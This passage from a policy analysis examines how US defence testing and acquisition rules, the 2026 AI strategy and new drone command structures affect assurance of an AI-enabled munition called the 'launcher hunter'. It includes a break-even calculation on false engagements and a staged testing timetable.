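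GAO made 13 recommendations. In most of them, it asked the department's own testing offices, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each to do the same three things: involve testers in acquisition strategies, plan repeated rounds of testing with digital tools, and write agreements for continuous feedback from users. In the last, it recommended that the office in charge of purchasing policy make programmes take testers' advice.

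The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Army and the Air Force accepted all of theirs. The Navy rejected user agreements because its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators on what to measure. GAO replied that the policy does not guarantee feedback throughout testing. That seems right, because a crew that helps decide in the first month what to measure on the launcher hunter may never see a confusing screen that engineers add a year later.

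The department agreed that testers should help write acquisition strategies, but said its testing policies cannot require this. The purchasing office would have to change its rules. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department planned to finish that change by January 2028, and all 13 recommendations were still open. If a launcher hunter programme began in December 2026, it could be a year into development before the new rule took effect.

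A rule that programmes must involve testers early may not be enough. Air Force policy already requires developmental testers to help with acquisition strategies, yet Air Force testers told GAO that programmes usually set up the joint test team too late. An assurance organisation could make the rule harder to ignore by starting the countdown to its own decision deadline only after the programme has shown that testers saw the draft contract.

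The comparison is good evidence that testers get involved late, but GAO did not measure how many months an earlier start would save. Companies also have more freedom to release an unfinished product. The first version of the launcher hunter could leave out night flying or the second type of launcher, but it would have to be able to recognise a tanker. A minimum viable product for a weapon should have a small operating envelope and full evidence for everything inside it.

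### Where the software route is silent on AI

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase of the software route. One uses AI to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other is an ordinary programme that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the rules make clear to a programme office what to write, who is responsible or when to make a decision. They found the rules generally adequate for the flight planner, but for the AI programme the rules fully covered only one concern.

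| Concern | Coverage for the AI program | What the rules leave out | Possible result for the launcher hunter's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Full, if the office also uses CDAO's guidance | The core rules say little about performance that varies with conditions | An office that has not found the guidance tests it like ordinary software |
| Data and rights | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data | The army owns the images but cannot retrain the software, because nobody kept the labels |
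| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings | Investigators cannot tell whether bad data or tampering caused a mistaken dive |
| Upkeep after release | Partial | Triggers for retraining or a new approval | A retrained model goes out as a routine update |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that checks it | Developers start work before anyone has asked how an operator will stop the weapon |

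The full mark for testing is generous, because a busy programme office may never look for CDAO's separate guidance. The rating for upkeep also relies on a 2025 White House budget office memo on buying AI, which recommends test data that the agency controls and standards that each new version must meet. The memo may not bind a targeting programme, since the White House describes the budget office's companion memo as covering systems outside national security.

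The gap on human oversight is probably smaller for the launcher hunter than for the program in the study. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review before formal development for autonomous weapons, but not for software that only recommends targets to an operator.

Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the software route. Programmes on it would have to write a data annex and say in advance what would trigger retraining, a return to the previous version or a new approval. This would help most in small offices, where nobody may know what to ask a supplier for. The evidence for it is limited. One analyst did all the rating, using rules collected in November 2025, and the study covers only the steps before development begins. The study shows where the rules are vague, but real programmes may have filled the gaps themselves.

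### The push for speed in 2026

In November 2025, before GAO published its report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to reduce test oversight, streamline testing requirements and modernise test facilities. GAO had already finished its analysis, so it did not assess the order.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the newer name for the Department of Defense. It started seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms, AI agents for battle planning and faster simulation. Each has a single leader and had to give a first demonstration within six months. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic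 inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It could not waive DOT&E's power to approve test plans for major programmes, because Congress wrote that into law. But the software route's instructions and the testing policies that GAO examined are only departmental policy. So is Directive 3000.09, and the strategy does not exempt it from the Board's waivers. If the Board's power extends that far, the Board could use its monthly meetings to waive testing rules that even the Deputy Secretary's emergency waiver leaves in place. Emil Michael oversees both the Board and CDAO's testers.

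Some barriers should be removed. The strategy promises that offices will quickly accept one another's security approvals, which could save a program from repeating a test. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, say that removing many of the old barriers was long overdue. An assurance organisation could help the Board by listing tests that have never changed a decision, and in return could ask for a written reason whenever the Board waives a test that protects bystanders.

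**The 30-day model rule** requires CDAO to arrange deliveries from AI vendors so that the armed forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The ability to do this becomes a main criterion for choosing vendors, but the strategy does not order every office to switch models each month. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month mandate to NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, but its text contains no such deadline.

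Testers could work within the rule's 30-day limit if vendors gave them each model before its public release. Suppose installing a model on a secret network takes 12 days. Testers who receive it on the day of public release have 18 days left, while those who receive it three weeks earlier have 39. The department already considers speed when it chooses a vendor, and it could give credit for early access too.

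**NSPM-11** made assurance one of four pillars of national security AI, beside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The White House ordered the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods by 3 October. The NSA protects secret networks as well as collecting intelligence, so it is well placed to write tests for tampering. It is less obviously suited to writing tests for whether a munition confuses tankers with launchers. The memorandum also called for an AI test range, if Congress pays for it. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to the work. That is largely fair, because the memorandum assigns the writing of test methods but does not require anyone to apply them to a particular weapon.

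**The manager for unmanned systems** has much more power. Hegseth created the post on 29 June to run most of the department's drone and autonomy programmes, and the manager reports to the Deputy Secretary. The portfolio covers small and medium-sized drones, so it would probably include the launcher hunter. It excludes existing major programmes and some other large projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*.

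Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs budgets and purchases, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. This could be useful after an accident, since one person could stop deliveries the same day. But that person would also have promised the Deputy Secretary a production schedule. The memo does not mention DOT&E, and testing is not among the ten functions that the manager must staff first.

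The Autonomous Warfare Command would put the armed services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. The idea had support in Congress before Hegseth announced his version on 30 September. A Senate committee advanced its own plan for such a command about three weeks before he created the manager's post, according to *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* in Inside Unmanned Systems.

Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November from Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. It set deadlines of 4 December for guidance to the armed forces, 31 December for talks with Congress about purchasing powers, and 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander. The command should reach its initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the Defense Secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate. With purchasing powers, the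 command could buy the drones it uses. Its crews could then tell the buyers directly when a drone kept losing its way, but the lorry drivers underneath could not.

| Measure | What it speeds up | Who is responsible for testing |
|---|---|---|
| January AI strategy | Seven projects, with demonstrations due by July 2026 | No one named; CDAO measures speed, use and effect on missions |
| Barrier Removal Board | Waivers of non-statutory rules | No one named |
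| 30-day model rule | Delivery of new AI models | No one named; CDAO arranges the deliveries |
| NSPM-11 | Adoption of AI across national security agencies | Named officials write the methods; no one is named to test a given system |
| Manager for unmanned systems | Purchase and production of most drones | The manager oversees operational testing |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Use of drones across the armed forces | No one named in the published deadlines |

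The armed services still have their own test agencies, so testing can happen even where no one is named as responsible for it, but no particular official has to explain a missing test. Having fewer rules did not guarantee speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and has not said how the projects are going.

### Does delay cost more than an imperfect weapon?

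Hegseth's strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean that a system does what people intend. This is a serious argument, because an air force loses crews while it waits for the launcher hunter, and some faults appear only in combat anyway. The Department of War wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

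Ukraine is the best-known example of updating weapons while they are in use. Its drone makers keep changing radios and software because Russian jamming keeps changing. But the Ukrainian companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike with an operator, and updating a weapon in use is much safer when someone can reject its mistakes.

It also works best for faults that users notice. A crew will complain the same day if the launcher hunter flies in circles, but may never learn that it hit a milk tanker behind enemy lines. The strategy could miss the same faults, because it bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A munition that destroys many launchers and a few milk tankers could do well on both measures.

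Kane and Chaudhry reply that hasty testing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. The West Point cadets give this some support, since they paid more attention to a well-tested adviser. Combat can also expose problems that a rushed test missed, as when Russian jamming interfered with Ukrainian soldiers' American Ghost drones. But the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, although tests had already shown it misidentifying aircraft. Operators can therefore trust a poorly tested system too much as well as too little, and too much trust is more dangerous when a weapon fires by itself.

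Neither side can show it is right without knowing how often the launcher hunter attacks the wrong target. Suppose the army loses a two-person aircrew every two months without the launcher hunter, and that using it would prevent all of these losses. A six-month delay would then lead to six deaths. The launcher hunter would have made 250 flights in that time. If each attack on a wrong target kills two people, three such attacks would kill as many people as the delay, so the break-even rate is three in 250 flights, or about one in 83.

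| False engagements | Expected deaths from them in six months | Deaths from waiting six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 flight in 83 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 flight in 50 | 10 | 6 |

Hegseth would be right in the first case and wrong in the last, and nobody can know before testing which case applies. Testers need 249 flights without a false engagement to rule out a rate above the break-even point with 95% confidence, which takes 25 days at ten flights a day. At the same pace, 2,995 flights would take about ten months, during which the army would lose ten aircrew. On these figures, both a ten-month wait and a refusal to wait one month would be hard to defend.

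The calculation favours speed because it assumes that the munition saves every crew and counts a bystander's death as no worse than that of a pilot who accepted the risk. Many people would reject trading one death for the other, and the law does not let an army do so freely. Passing this test would therefore show only that the case for moving quickly is plausible. The army would still need a way to protect bystanders while it gathered the rest of the evidence.

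### A timetable for the launcher hunter

The army could start with a version that needs permission before every dive and remove that restriction in stages. In this invented timetable, assurance work runs alongside development.

| Month | Buyers, makers and crews | Assurance organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Write the requirements | Two testers help to choose measures and fix the limit on false engagements |
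| 4 | Sign the contract | Checks that it gives testers the data they need |
| 5–14 | Develop the munition and issue new software every month | Tests each version on held-back images within three working days; from month 10, records vehicles from reconnaissance drones |
| 15 | Freeze the design | Makes 249 flights with inert warheads; tests the runtime monitor, radio link and abort button |
| 16 | Train the first crews | Has 30 days to make a decision |
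| 17–22 | Fly by day, with an operator approving each dive | Counts refused dives and near misses |
| 23–28 | Fly without approval over roads with at most ten other vehicles per flight | Continues recording in other regions and seasons |
| From 29 | Fly over roads with up to fifty other vehicles | Narrows the envelope if the evidence changes |

The contract affects the schedule more than anything else does. It should give testers the software, scores and test records they need, and the right to use them for as long as the army keeps the weapon. Buyers should ask for all this while several suppliers are still competing, because once the army has chosen a supplier it would have to pay whatever that supplier charged. If two suppliers offer similar munitions and only one will share its match scores, the army can choose that one.

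Testers can reuse the recordings. Twenty reconnaissance drones would record 300,000 encounters in 100 days, but many would show the same parked lorries. If testers count only one in ten as independent, that leaves 30,000, which is enough evidence for unsupervised flights over roads with ten other vehicles, provided the software makes no mistakes.

Sixty drones recording for a year from month 17 would add about 3.3 million encounters, which would count as about 330,000 on the same assumption. That would support the stricter rate of one error in 100,000 vehicles, which the busier roads require. When the makers change the software, testers can run the new version on the stored images within hours, as long as they have kept most of those images secret.

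The deadlines should bind the organisation as well as the makers. Its 30 days would start when the makers hand over a complete set of records, and would pause if something is missing. When the 30 days ran out, the case would go to the Defense Secretary. The two sides could keep a shared log of who was waiting for whom. If the munition were late, the log might show that testers spent eight days on their report and the makers took seven weeks to send the flight data.

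Each new stage depends on evidence, so the dates after month 16 are the earliest possible. If operators refuse three dives at cranes in month 19, the munition still needs their permission until engineers have fixed the fault and testers have checked the new version. The senior officials who must approve fielding an autonomous weapon could decide around month 22, with six months of records from real flights.

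Under this plan, the organisation delays first use by about two months, with one month for final trials and one for a decision. If it instead arrived at the end of month 14 with no data rights, it might need a year to negotiate for the software, more than three months to make the recordings and two months for the final steps. The first crews would then get the munition around month 32, even if the munition passed every test. Replacing a bad camera could add another nine months.

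If testers start early, some of their work will be wasted on programmes that fail for other reasons. But two salaries for a few months cost far less than refitting 200 munitions. Starting early also gives the army something to use in an emergency. If a war began in month 12, the army could bring forward the version that needs an operator's approval, because that stage depends more on the radio link and the controls than on hundreds of thousands of recorded vehicles. Crews would have to keep the munition on its rail whenever the enemy jammed the link.
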